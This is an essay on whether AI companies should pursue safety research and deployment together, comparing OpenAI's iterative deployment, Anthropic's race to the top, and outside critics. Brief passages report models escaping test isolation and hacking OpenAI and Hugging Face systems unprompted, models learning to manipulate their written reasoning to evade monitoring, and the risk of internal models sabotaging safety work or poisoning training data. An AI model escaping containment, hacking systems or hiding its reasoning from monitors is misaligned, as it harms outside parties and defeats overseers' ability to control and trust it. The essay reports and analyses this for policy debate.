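# Should AI companies pursue safety research and beneficial deployment together or separately?

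## What AI companies do, and what separating safety from deployment could mean

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Few companies can afford to build one. The research group Epoch AI placed five developers at the frontier of AI computing power in late 2025. OpenAI had committed to spend about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

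AI companies commonly say that they exist to benefit humanity, and several also say that their technology could do enormous harm. That gives them two jobs, beneficial deployment and safety research. Beneficial deployment means putting AI to uses that help people, in medicine or education for instance, whether or not those uses earn money. Safety research is work meant to make AI models less likely to cause serious harm. It includes alignment, which is making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and protection against misuse, such as stopping a model from helping with a cyberattack. People disagree about whether one organisation should do both jobs, and in what order, partly because "together" and "separately" can mean at least five different things.

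### Three uses of compute

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) sorts a frontier company's compute into three uses. Capability research trains stronger models and tests better methods. Safety research makes those models less likely to cause harm. The third use is serving customers through inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions, write code or do other paid work.

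Most of the money spent on capability research goes into trying things out. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data and basic research.

Safety research, model development, and customer use all draw on the same chips. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", and Gan notes that the company also reports more demand for compute than it has been able to meet. Chip time used for a safety experiment therefore can't be used to improve the next model or serve paying customers.

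In practice, the uses overlap. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies publish how they use their chips, and it needs more than three categories to cover those uses. Safeguard classifiers, which monitor for misuse, get their own category because they are a safety expense that grows with the number of customers. Some customer conversations are later used in training, so the same computation serves a user today and improves a model later. Chips also sit idle.

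The hardest line to draw is between safety research and capability research. A method that gets a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and a better product. Capability spillover is the extent to which a piece of safety research also makes models more capable. Dean and Larsen count work as capability work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that the simplest rule without loopholes would count everything an AI company does as capability work. They reject that rule, partly because it would leave companies no compute for safety, but they would still rather wrongly count a harmless project as capability work than exempt a risky one. Both pairs are writing rules for slowing AI down, and they worry about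 companies relabelling their projects. Someone who only wants to know where a given safety project is best done could reasonably count more work as safety research.

### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI development as a series of stages that often overlap. Developers first collect and clean data, filtering out duplicates and some harmful material. Pre-training then uses large amounts of compute to give the model its general abilities. Fine-tuning shapes how the model behaves, often using hand-labelled examples. The company tests the model, decides who may use it, and continues to monitor and update it afterwards.

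A company's own staff can usually use a model before the public can. Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model for its own work, often before or without public release. The word "deployment" alone is ambiguous. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on how companies govern internal deployment, found that "deploy" could in most cases mean more than commercial release.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as internal deployment. A common definition covers only models that nobody outside the developer can use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, instead count any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models, even if the public can also use it. Their definition seems more useful, because a model can keep helping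 to build its successor after it is released to customers.

A developer can benefit considerably from using a model before selling it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Its staff used the model widely in the later part of development, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* charts the start of internal access separately from the release. When the company polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

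Models can also pose risks before their public release. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model used inside a company could manipulate safety research, insert weaknesses into code or poison the next model's training data. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. A company with no products may therefore still have deployed something dangerous, because keeping a model from the public prevents misuse by customers but doesn't stop the model from acting inside the company.

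Public release means making a model available to people outside the company, as a product or through paid access. It can happen in stages. According to Gan, Anthropic told investors that it has delayed some releases and initially limited access to some models so that safety measures could keep pace.

Three terms about speed come up throughout the debate. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build better AI models. Anthropic reserves the phrase for the extreme case, in which a system designs and develops its own successor without people. It wrote that this had not happened yet, although Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the phrase more loosely in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI, which he says has already begun across the industry. Takeoff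 is the period in which AI goes from automating much of AI research to surpassing experts in nearly every field; Gan uses a scenario in which it lasts 18 months. People with short timelines expect AI that can do most expert work within a few years.

### Five things a company can join or separate

The mission is the most visible of the five. A company can put benefit and safety into one statement of purpose, or an organisation can exist for safety alone. Anthropic combines the two in its legal structure as well as its publicity. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it is a public benefit corporation that must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people it affects, and a stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A shared mission settles little by itself, because two organisations can have the same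 mission and nothing else in common.

Safety research and deployment can also be separated by organisation and funding. A company can fund safety research from its own sales, or a separate body can do the research on grants and donations. Some arrangements fall in between. At Anthropic, a trust of financially disinterested trustees can elect a majority of the board, while a company owned by Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other stockholder matters. This arrangement takes some of the control away from the people who profit but keeps research and sales in one firm. Another in-between arrangement is to use embedded evaluators, outside assessors who answer to another organisation but have access close to that of an employee. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them, citing the supervisors who work inside banks.

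Within a company, safety researchers may have their own department or work in the groups that train models and build products. OpenAI chose a separate department in 2023 when it set up its Superalignment team and promised the team's work a fifth of the compute the company had secured by then. Researchers in a separate department can better protect their agenda, but those in the training group are present when someone decides how to train the next model.

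The timing of safety work is a separate choice. Companies can do it before they release products, alongside product work, or after release, when users have found faults. They can also pace development, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. In Amodei's proposed version, training continues, but companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so.

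The last of the five is compute. A company can reserve a share of its chips for safety research or let all projects compete for a common pool. This choice is the easiest of the five to overlook from outside, because a company may have a joint mission and well-integrated teams and still give its safety researchers too few chips to test anything on a large model. Some proposals would limit companies' choice. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research, as Gan reports.

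A company can mix its answers. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. in 2024 to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The founders said they would advance safety and capabilities together and sell nothing until they had built it. Under this plan, safety and capability research share a mission, an organisation and chips. Products come later and use no compute in the meantime, and investors provide the money that customers otherwise would. Calling such a company "separate" or "integrated" is confusing unless one says which of the five is meant, because the company is separate in some and integrated in others.

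### Two questions that people often run together

The example also shows that whether safety research belongs alongside capability research is a separate question from whether it belongs alongside products. The largest companies do all three in one place, so it is easy to mistake an argument about one question for an argument about the other.

The complaint that customers pull staff and chips away from safety work, if correct, counts against selling products. It is not a reason to keep safety researchers away from the people who train frontier models. The worry about capability spillover, however, concerns doing safety research next to capability research, and it would remain even if the company never sold anything.

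Arguments for doing safety research and deployment together need to be sorted in the same way. Amodei writes that studying the alignment of the AI models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but that researchers can learn a lot from current models about how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. If so, safety researchers need access to strong models, but it does not follow that anybody has to sell those models.

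In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which agents running on Claude worked on an open problem in safety research, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the performance of the weak supervisor and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so this is some way from automated safety research. But the work required a capable model, not customers, and an outside group with access to the model could have afforded it. Some of the case for working inside a frontier AI company rests on conflating access to its models with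 employment there.

### The four positions

OpenAI is the best-known proponent of the view that companies should release models to learn how to make them safe. It calls this practice iterative deployment, in which a company releases a series of gradually stronger models and uses what it learns from each release to make the next one safer.

Anthropic holds that a commercial company can compete on safety and so push its rivals to match its safety practices, which it calls a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents this as the theory on which Amodei helped found the company. OpenAI and Anthropic give the same answer to both of the questions above, since each does safety research alongside capability research and products. They differ mainly in what they expect their products to achieve, though these expectations overlap because Anthropic also learns from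 its releases.

Safe Superintelligence aims to solve safety before selling products. It plans to build superintelligence without releasing any products along the way, an approach it calls a "straight shot."

The remaining position is that safety research should happen outside the companies that build frontier models. One organization that takes this position is LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025 to work on safer kinds of AI away from commercial pressure.

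## The case for releasing models in order to learn how to make them safe

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that nobody could plan from theory alone for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, and that ideas that seem right in theory often turn out strangely in practice. It therefore wanted to release weaker systems first and learn from them, to minimise situations in which people have only one chance to get things right.

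Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gave three reasons for iterative deployment: the company learns about safety and misuse from releases, society gets time to adapt, and people get the benefits of AI. In it, OpenAI defines safety as enabling AI's good effects by mitigating its bad ones. By that definition, withholding a useful model is at best half a success, because nobody gets the good effects. Some critics instead think of safety mainly as avoiding catastrophe.

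### From one release to the next

OpenAI begins the cycle by testing what a new model can do and how it might cause harm. It then releases the model and keeps testing, because real use turns up things that laboratory experiments miss. The company looks for three kinds of failure. People may misuse a model, for example to run scams or spread personalised propaganda. A misaligned model may do things its user never intended, or undermine human control. AI may also disrupt society simply by changing it quickly, for instance by increasing inequality.

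Suppose criminals start using a new model to write phishing messages, which trick people into giving up their passwords. The company can study how they do it, train the model to refuse such requests and build a monitor to catch the requests that still get through. Banks and email providers see the same messages and improve their filters. When the company trains a stronger model, it already has the monitor, the training data and some idea of how the criminals will respond. The stronger model may write more convincing messages, but the company, banks and email providers will have experience dealing with AI-written phishing.

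Laws and institutions change more slowly than software. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that a gradual transition would let people experience AI's benefits and downsides for themselves, adapt the economy and put regulation in place while the stakes were still relatively low. This part of the argument most clearly requires public release, because a company may find many of a model's technical faults by using it internally, but legislators and schools can't adapt to a model they have never seen.

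OpenAI also wrote that safety and capabilities often have to advance together, and that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. In 2025, it gave the examples of using GPT-4 to help write content policy and make moderation decisions, and using the reasoning abilities of a later model, o1, to improve o1's own alignment. Both methods depended on having a strong model but not obviously on selling it, so they are weak evidence for public release.

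OpenAI has also made a political argument for release. In 2023 it expected that wide access would decentralise power and bring more people's ideas into research. In June 2026, its *Built for broad benefit* similarly argued that the future is safer if power is broadly distributed, because more of the world can then help to build resilience. This argument would hold even if releases taught the company nothing, but it gets weaker as models become more dangerous in the hands of a few malicious users, since wide release gives them access too.

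OpenAI said in 2023 that the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing models could shift, for example if releases helped malicious actors or accelerated an unsafe race, and that it would then significantly change its plans. In 2025 it said it might limit a model to trusted users, or release tools that an AI had developed instead of the AI itself. It did not say in either text what evidence would make it change its plans.

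### The assumption that progress is continuous

Lessons from one model help with the next only if the two are similar enough. OpenAI states this assumption by contrasting two ways AI might develop. In a "discontinuous" world, AI systems solve toy problems until one suddenly changes everything. A company can then learn little from today's models about the one that matters, and can at most practise by treating weak models with far more caution than they seem to need. In a "continuous" world, the first AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and a company makes the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI says it used to expect a discontinuous world and now expects a continuous one, in which "deployment aids rather than opposes safety."

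OpenAI thinks this difference also explains why some people saw the release of ChatGPT as an opportunity to learn, while others saw it as a setback for safety. The first group expected continuous progress, and the second expected a sudden jump. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, disagrees in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He argues that ChatGPT's main effects were to set off a surge of spending on AI, bring OpenAI money and attention, and help turn it into a product company. These effects have little to do with whether progress is continuous, so a person could fully accept OpenAI's premise and still think the release did harm by speeding up the race.

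The word "continuous" can also mislead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from superintelligence, published a reply to OpenAI by one of its writers, who does not speak for the whole institute. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* points out that forecasters usually call progress continuous when it follows the existing trend. A smooth trend can still be very steep. OpenAI predicts that the world after AGI will probably differ from today's more than today's differs from the 1500s, and that the transformation will start within a few years. The MIRI writer argues that being able to predict change on that scale doesn't make it any safer.

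Mowshowitz accepts that releasing models is helpful for now, given proper precautions. But he worries about what he calls phase changes, points at which existing precautions stop working or no longer fit the threat. He thinks several past OpenAI systems, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, plausibly brought one, and he expects the most important ones to lie ahead. He also thinks safety methods are likely to fail around the time failure becomes much more dangerous, because greater capability contributes to both the failure and the danger.

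Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, doubts that OpenAI's releases are close enough together. He thinks iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time, and he said some of OpenAI's new systems could differ significantly from what it had deployed before (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

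Frequent releases give the public smaller changes to adapt to, but they don't reduce the jumps in ability between training runs. If a new training method produces a large jump, the company can release a weakened version first and let people adjust, but its own researchers still have to deal with the full model as soon as it finishes training. Danger can also increase suddenly even when ability increases gradually. A model's skill at breaking into computers may rise steadily from one version to the next, but the first version that can escape its test environment creates a new kind of problem. OpenAI concedes part of this when it calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Such insights are good enough as long as the company can recover from its mistakes.

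### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI cites GPT-2, a language model from February 2019, as an example of how it acted when it expected a discontinuous world. According to Nolan, GPT-2 could write poetry and several coherent paragraphs but often drifted into gibberish if asked for more. OpenAI feared misuse, so it withheld the full model and its code and gave a few news outlets limited access to a demo. Many academic researchers thought the fears were overblown or disingenuous, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI later released a partial version and, months after that, the full model. In 2025, it described this approach as treating a system with "outsized caution" relative to its apparent power.

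Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, was closely involved in the discussions about GPT-2 and rejects this account. He wrote that the release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment. OpenAI released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, and many security experts thanked it for its caution. He added that none of that caution was based on the idea that AGI would arrive suddenly.

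Brundage seems right about the sequence of events. Releasing a model in parts and checking the effects after each release is very close to what OpenAI now recommends. OpenAI also appears to have changed its text. Mowshowitz quotes the company as writing that it "didn't release" GPT-2, while the current version reads "initially didn't release." OpenAI's motives at the time are harder to determine from outside, because people there may have supported the decision for different reasons.

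The feared misuse never amounted to much, but Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's caution in 2019 looks silly only in hindsight. Nobody knew at the time what the effects would be. Critics wanted OpenAI to publish the full model at once for anyone to download, and a developer can't recall a model once it has been downloaded. A staged release let OpenAI learn the effects while it could still stop. He therefore distinguishes open from closed iterative deployment. A company that keeps control of its model can release it more aggressively, because it has better options if something goes wrong.

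Brundage's larger worry is about the burden of proof. He thinks OpenAI's account of GPT-2 makes concerns look alarmist unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and that without such evidence the company will "just keep shipping." Scott Alexander had raised a similar concern about the 2023 text in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He compared OpenAI to an oil company that promises to do the right thing about climate change someday. He suggested that such a company may wait for a final proof of crisis that never comes, and so never have to stop pumping oil.

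OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment, but its published rules contain a partial answer. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that it tries to prepare safeguards for harms that have not yet occurred. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. OpenAI must therefore act on what a model can do, without waiting for anyone to be harmed. But OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of the internal group that judges the safeguards, although a board committee oversees their decisions. Capability thresholds also help only with dangers that somebody has thought to test for.

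### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Learning from releases means accepting some harm. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful behaviour before developers have fully dealt with it. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public." OpenAI can reply that the harms from weak models are small, and that society can correct them and come out better prepared. That reply assumes people will be able to correct the mistake, an assumption MIRI's author disputes.

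MIRI's response argues that nobody learns anything from an error that kills everyone, so if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing human extinction, companies should wait to build it until they know how to avoid that outcome. On this view, uncertainty is no reason to go ahead, because scientists can also reason from evidence they already have. For example, the last 50,000 years of life on Earth provide evidence that more intelligent minds have a strategic advantage over less intelligent ones. Building smarter systems and competing with them would test this principle further, but the response holds that scientific honor doesn't oblige us to run that experiment.

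OpenAI had part of this danger in mind in 2023, when it spoke of minimising situations with only one chance to get things right. Practice on weaker systems should leave fewer unknowns for the stronger ones. But at some point a company will run, for the first time, a system that could do irreversible damage, and all its earlier experience will come from systems that couldn't.

OpenAI hopes that AI itself will help with that step. It believes people can use increased intelligence to align superintelligence, but admits this is "not yet proven." A MIRI writer calls this plan dangerous because a model capable enough to solve alignment may also be capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows how far apart those two levels of capability are, or whether they differ meaningfully.

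The author also dismisses one of OpenAI's examples of a safety method that improves with capability, the use of AI-written critiques to help people notice flaws in a model's output. The author's reason is that this research dates from June 2022, a year before OpenAI announced that its current techniques would not scale to superintelligence. The timing is weaker evidence than the author suggests. OpenAI warned that people won't be able to reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves, and AI-written critiques are an attempt to help them do it. No one knows whether they will help enough. The author's better point is that a company which thinks its product could cause human extinction ought to show that it won't, rather than leave the public to prove the danger.

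This argument does not depend on public release, since a superintelligence used only inside a company would pose the same risk. It is an argument against making AI more capable before anyone knows how to control it, so a person could accept it and still want companies to sell their existing models. Its strength depends on how much damage one failed system could do. Someone who expects each new model to gain only a modest advantage over people and other AI systems can believe that the world would survive several alignment failures and learn from them.

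An OpenAI safety researcher has offered a different reply, about how to find out whether the danger is real. When OpenAI launched a blog on alignment research, it said there that it was researching how to develop and deploy AI capable of recursive self-improvement. In the LessWrong discussion of *Announcing OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*, a commenter objected that the safety team should try to determine whether anyone can do this safely, and should argue against it if not. OpenAI's side agreed that the company shouldn't do it if it couldn't be done safely.

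The researcher then separated the general question, whether any version of recursive self-improvement would be safe, from a narrower one, whether the path OpenAI is on looks safe so far. Experiments can probably answer the narrower question, because researchers can measure safety problems as they appear, try to fix them and see whether the fixes work. If the fixes fail, that evidence is the strongest case for stopping. The researcher thinks studying a particular path is also the best way to gather evidence on the general question, but concedes it has "more risk surface" than settling that question in advance.

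The researcher describes this as iterative deployment applied to an internal deployment, so the method can be used without customers. It also comes close to what Mowshowitz asks for, since he thinks iterative deployment can be great only if a company uses it partly to work out when to stop. But the plan will work only if warning signs appear, in a form people can recognise, before a system can do irreversible damage. Someone with the power to stop must also find those signs persuasive, which is the difficulty Alexander described for a company that profits from continuing.

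### OpenAI's safety requirements in late 2026

Warning signs did appear in 2026, when OpenAI ran models with reduced safeguards in internal cybersecurity tests to measure their full abilities. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The incident harmed an outside company but did not result from a public release.

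In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the incident alongside early evidence about an upcoming model, Astra, and described how new safeguards were guiding the pace of development. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person directing each step. OpenAI still planned to release it with stronger safeguards.

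The 2025 framework already required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not the company planned to release it. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a broader rule for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards success. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such training run at the frontier. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind that other safety-critical industries use.

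Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief scientist had argued for the idea behind this rule in *An Alien Mind*, writing that "scaling AI systems has to be constrained by our confidence in safety" (Pachocki, 2026). He thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

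His essay also makes the continuity assumption harder to rely on. Pachocki expects that if AI development continues on its current path, the next few years will bring capability jumps as large as those since 2023, or larger. This doesn't strictly contradict what OpenAI wrote in 2025, because jumps can follow a trend. But he adds that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company and get harder to interpret as models improve.

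OpenAI checks whether alignment holds up mainly by monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out while it works. Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this method less and less. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing their reasoning down. If that continues, OpenAI will learn less about the next model from each successive round of testing and repair.

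Pachocki still supports learning by doing, though he never uses the phrase "iterative deployment." He argues that progress on alignment has generally been intertwined with progress in AI. For example, monitoring a model's written reasoning became possible only with models that reason in writing. He wants companies to build up safety cases step by step as models improve. A newer reason he gives for deployment is that society will need powerful, aligned AI to defend itself against other AI. OpenAI takes the same approach to regulation. In October, it urged governments to establish safeguards now, learn from experience and strengthen the rules as capabilities grow.

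The new requirements leave the cycle in place but add checks much earlier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate protections for three stages. Researchers contain models in isolated environments, then test their alignment and monitor them closely during internal deployment, and guard against misuse and misalignment at scale after external release. Requiring developers to argue for safety before training continues also puts more of the burden of proof on them, which partly addresses the complaints of Brundage and MIRI's author. The requirements don't meet the demand in MIRI's response that companies stop racing to build superintelligence. On November 30, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but they wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that it was imperative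 to continue building smarter AI.

Much of this is still a proposal. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and is still working on the framework that would turn its guidelines into rules. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted analysis on ai-today.org, reports that the November text would have developers show that their safeguards are adequate at each capability threshold in a series. It adds that OpenAI has not specified the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass it. According to the same analysis, OpenAI also says that it halted training and testing of its strongest models to improve safety and security, and that the halt put it at a competitive disadvantage. So the company has shown that it can stop for a time, but outsiders cannot predict what would make it stop again until it names a threshold.

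## The case for a commercial company that competes on safety

OpenAI justifies selling its models mainly by what it and the public learn from each release, while Anthropic relies more on its effect on other companies. In November 2026 Amodei restated the theory behind Anthropic's founding. He argued that several companies can build powerful AI, and that their choices heavily affect how dangerous it turns out to be. In this theory, a company that builds AI carefully and does well can influence the others' choices, making the total risk from AI lower than if the company had never existed.

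This is a much stronger claim than the claim that Anthropic's own models are safe. A company could build perfectly safe models and still leave the world worse off if its success led careless rivals to develop AI faster.

The theory is that safety research requires frontier models, which require revenue from products, and that a careful company that succeeds will change what rivals, recruits, customers and lawmakers expect. If only the last claim is false, Anthropic adds another frontier company with a good safety team but doesn't change those expectations.

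### Why a safety company would build frontier models

The first claim is that safety researchers need to work on frontier systems. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that this need is largely why the company exists, and gave four reasons for it. Many of the most serious problems may appear only in models near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One example is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles. Researchers also need to see how a method's results change as models grow. Finally, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expected that only work on those models could produce convincing evidence of the danger.

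Some safety research does not fit this argument. Anthropic said in the same essay that it planned to study deception by training it into models too small to do harm, and that it did not plan to try this on models capable of serious harm. Researchers can begin some of the most worrying work on small models, and need large ones mainly to check whether the findings still hold.

Anthropic added in a footnote that paid access to somebody else's model is not enough. Researchers who want to study a model's internal workings or retrain it need more than the ability to send it questions. This partly answers the argument that outside researchers need access to strong models, not jobs at the companies that build them. But a developer can choose to grant deeper access, as Anthropic now does for its embedded evaluators, although their job is to assess the company.

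The 2023 essay covers money much less thoroughly. In *Anthropic*, a set of critical notes on the essay, Matuschak objected that it never discussed the incentives of founders, funders or employees, all of whom would face "enormous net incentives to accelerate." Those incentives have since grown. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by The Information, put Anthropic's annualised revenue at a reported $70 billion and said Amodei still had to raise tens of billions for compute.

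Even very large sales do not pay for everything, so a frontier company also needs capital from investors. Revenue is one way to persuade them, but it isn't strictly necessary, at least for a while, since Safe Superintelligence has raised money without any products. Frontier models therefore depend less on products than safety research depends on frontier models. Products matter most for a company that wants to stay at the frontier for many years, because investors may tire of waiting.

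Anthropic was once more reluctant to release products. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude only after the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. It also generally kept its capability research unpublished to avoid speeding up the field. In 2023, Anthropic described being ahead as a reason for restraint. In his 2026 account, Amodei still treats it as a reason for restraint, but also as a source of influence.

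### How the race to the top works

Amodei describes several ways that influence can spread. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Detailed public reports on risk help outsiders oversee the industry. Responsible practices also attract talented people, which gives rivals a reason to adopt the same practices.

He explains this last way with an example from recruiting. Many candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice it is known for, which he calls X. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies become much more interested in X "almost without fail." He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media. Losing engineers over X gives a rival company enough reason to act, even if nobody there believes X is right.

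In Amodei's version of a "race to the top," Anthropic succeeds when rivals match one of its practices. That practice then stops being a recruiting advantage, so Anthropic has to keep finding new ones that people care about. He rejects the idea that the phrase means a rush to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

The mechanism should work best for practices that outsiders can see and that would hurt a rival less than losing the people who would otherwise leave. Publishing a risk report fits well, but holding back a profitable model doesn't unless many engineers or customers would leave over it. Zvi Mowshowitz also worries that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may cite such a practice because that is the expected answer, leading the other company to overestimate how much recruits care. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he still thinks the effects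 are usually good.

People seem to want to work at Anthropic. According to 虎嗅网's *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (2026), a profile on a Chinese business site, 44 people had moved there from OpenAI and nine had gone the other way. When Meta offered enormous pay to researchers across the industry, Anthropic lost two. But the same profile reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $60 billion. People might join for its safety practices, its shares or both, and the headcounts don't show which.

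Customers can also penalize a company for being careful. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic's safeguards against biological misuse are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that rivals use this in their sales pitches.

Laws avoid this problem because they bind even companies whose customers and recruits don't care about safety. Amodei says Anthropic played a key role in California's SB 53 and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed, when AI regulation was very unpopular. If he is right, Anthropic's influence on lawmakers may matter more than the example it sets for rivals, and that influence depends less on engineers' preferences.

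### Two races at once

Amodei admits to a tension in the strategy. The leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but being ahead "also accelerates the field." He says Anthropic has spent six years trying to manage this tension and has made many mistakes.

Mowshowitz thinks this admission undermines the strategy. He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, so it pushes its rivals to do both. He considers Anthropic's "top" "woefully inadequate," so he sees this as a bad trade in which rivals gain some useful but insufficient safety practices and everybody reaches superintelligence sooner. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can pursue the race to the top without being in the lead. Amodei says in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent in that case, but less powerfully.

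Anthropic has not been consistent about how far ahead a safety-focused company needs to be. Earlier in the autumn, it commented that "you can't do safety from second place." Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, included the remark in a list of complaints about the company, and Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled it better. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange, in which Amodei wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier. That is a weaker requirement than being first, because several companies are at the frontier at once.

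Whether Anthropic should try to lead depends on how much more influence the leader has than a close second, and on how much its effort to lead speeds everyone up. Nobody has good measurements of either. If the difference in influence is small, Anthropic could stay slightly behind, keep most of its influence with recruits and lawmakers, and put less pressure on rivals to hurry.

Even good measurements would not settle the disagreement, because Amodei and Mowshowitz also differ about how hard the problem is. Amodei believes careful choices can make the risks very small, and Mowshowitz complains that he asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks great to someone who believes the problems are difficult but solvable with its methods. If the problems are much harder than that, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone, including Anthropic.

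The 2023 essay gave more weight to the second possibility, describing a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people. Anthropic's role would then be to gather evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent catastrophe and to raise the alarm. Anthropic wrote that it should act as though this scenario might be true until it had enough evidence otherwise. Amodei still says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely. But the race to the top would help little at that point, because rivals would have to copy a decision not to build, and a company that made that decision would have nothing to offer customers or recruits.

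### The charge that safety talk is marketing

A more cynical objection is that Anthropic warns about danger because the warnings are good for business. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's proposals for strict regulation would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance or that its frightening scenarios were a marketing ploy. Quartz said the argument in one of his essays on AI risk might be sincere, but called the timing "marketing-grade" because the essay appeared on the same day as a Claude product update.

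Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, distinguishes several versions of the charge. One is that companies exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful. Another is that they talk about extinction to distract from present harms such as plagiarism. The most popular version is regulatory capture, in which companies use fear to obtain rules that only a few large, well-connected firms can satisfy. Alexander thinks all of these are clearly false, for three reasons.

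Alexander first argues that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Some people have also risked their own money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement clause when he left OpenAI in 2024. Geoffrey Hinton is a weaker example than Alexander suggests, because he worked at Google until he quit in 2023 to warn about AI.

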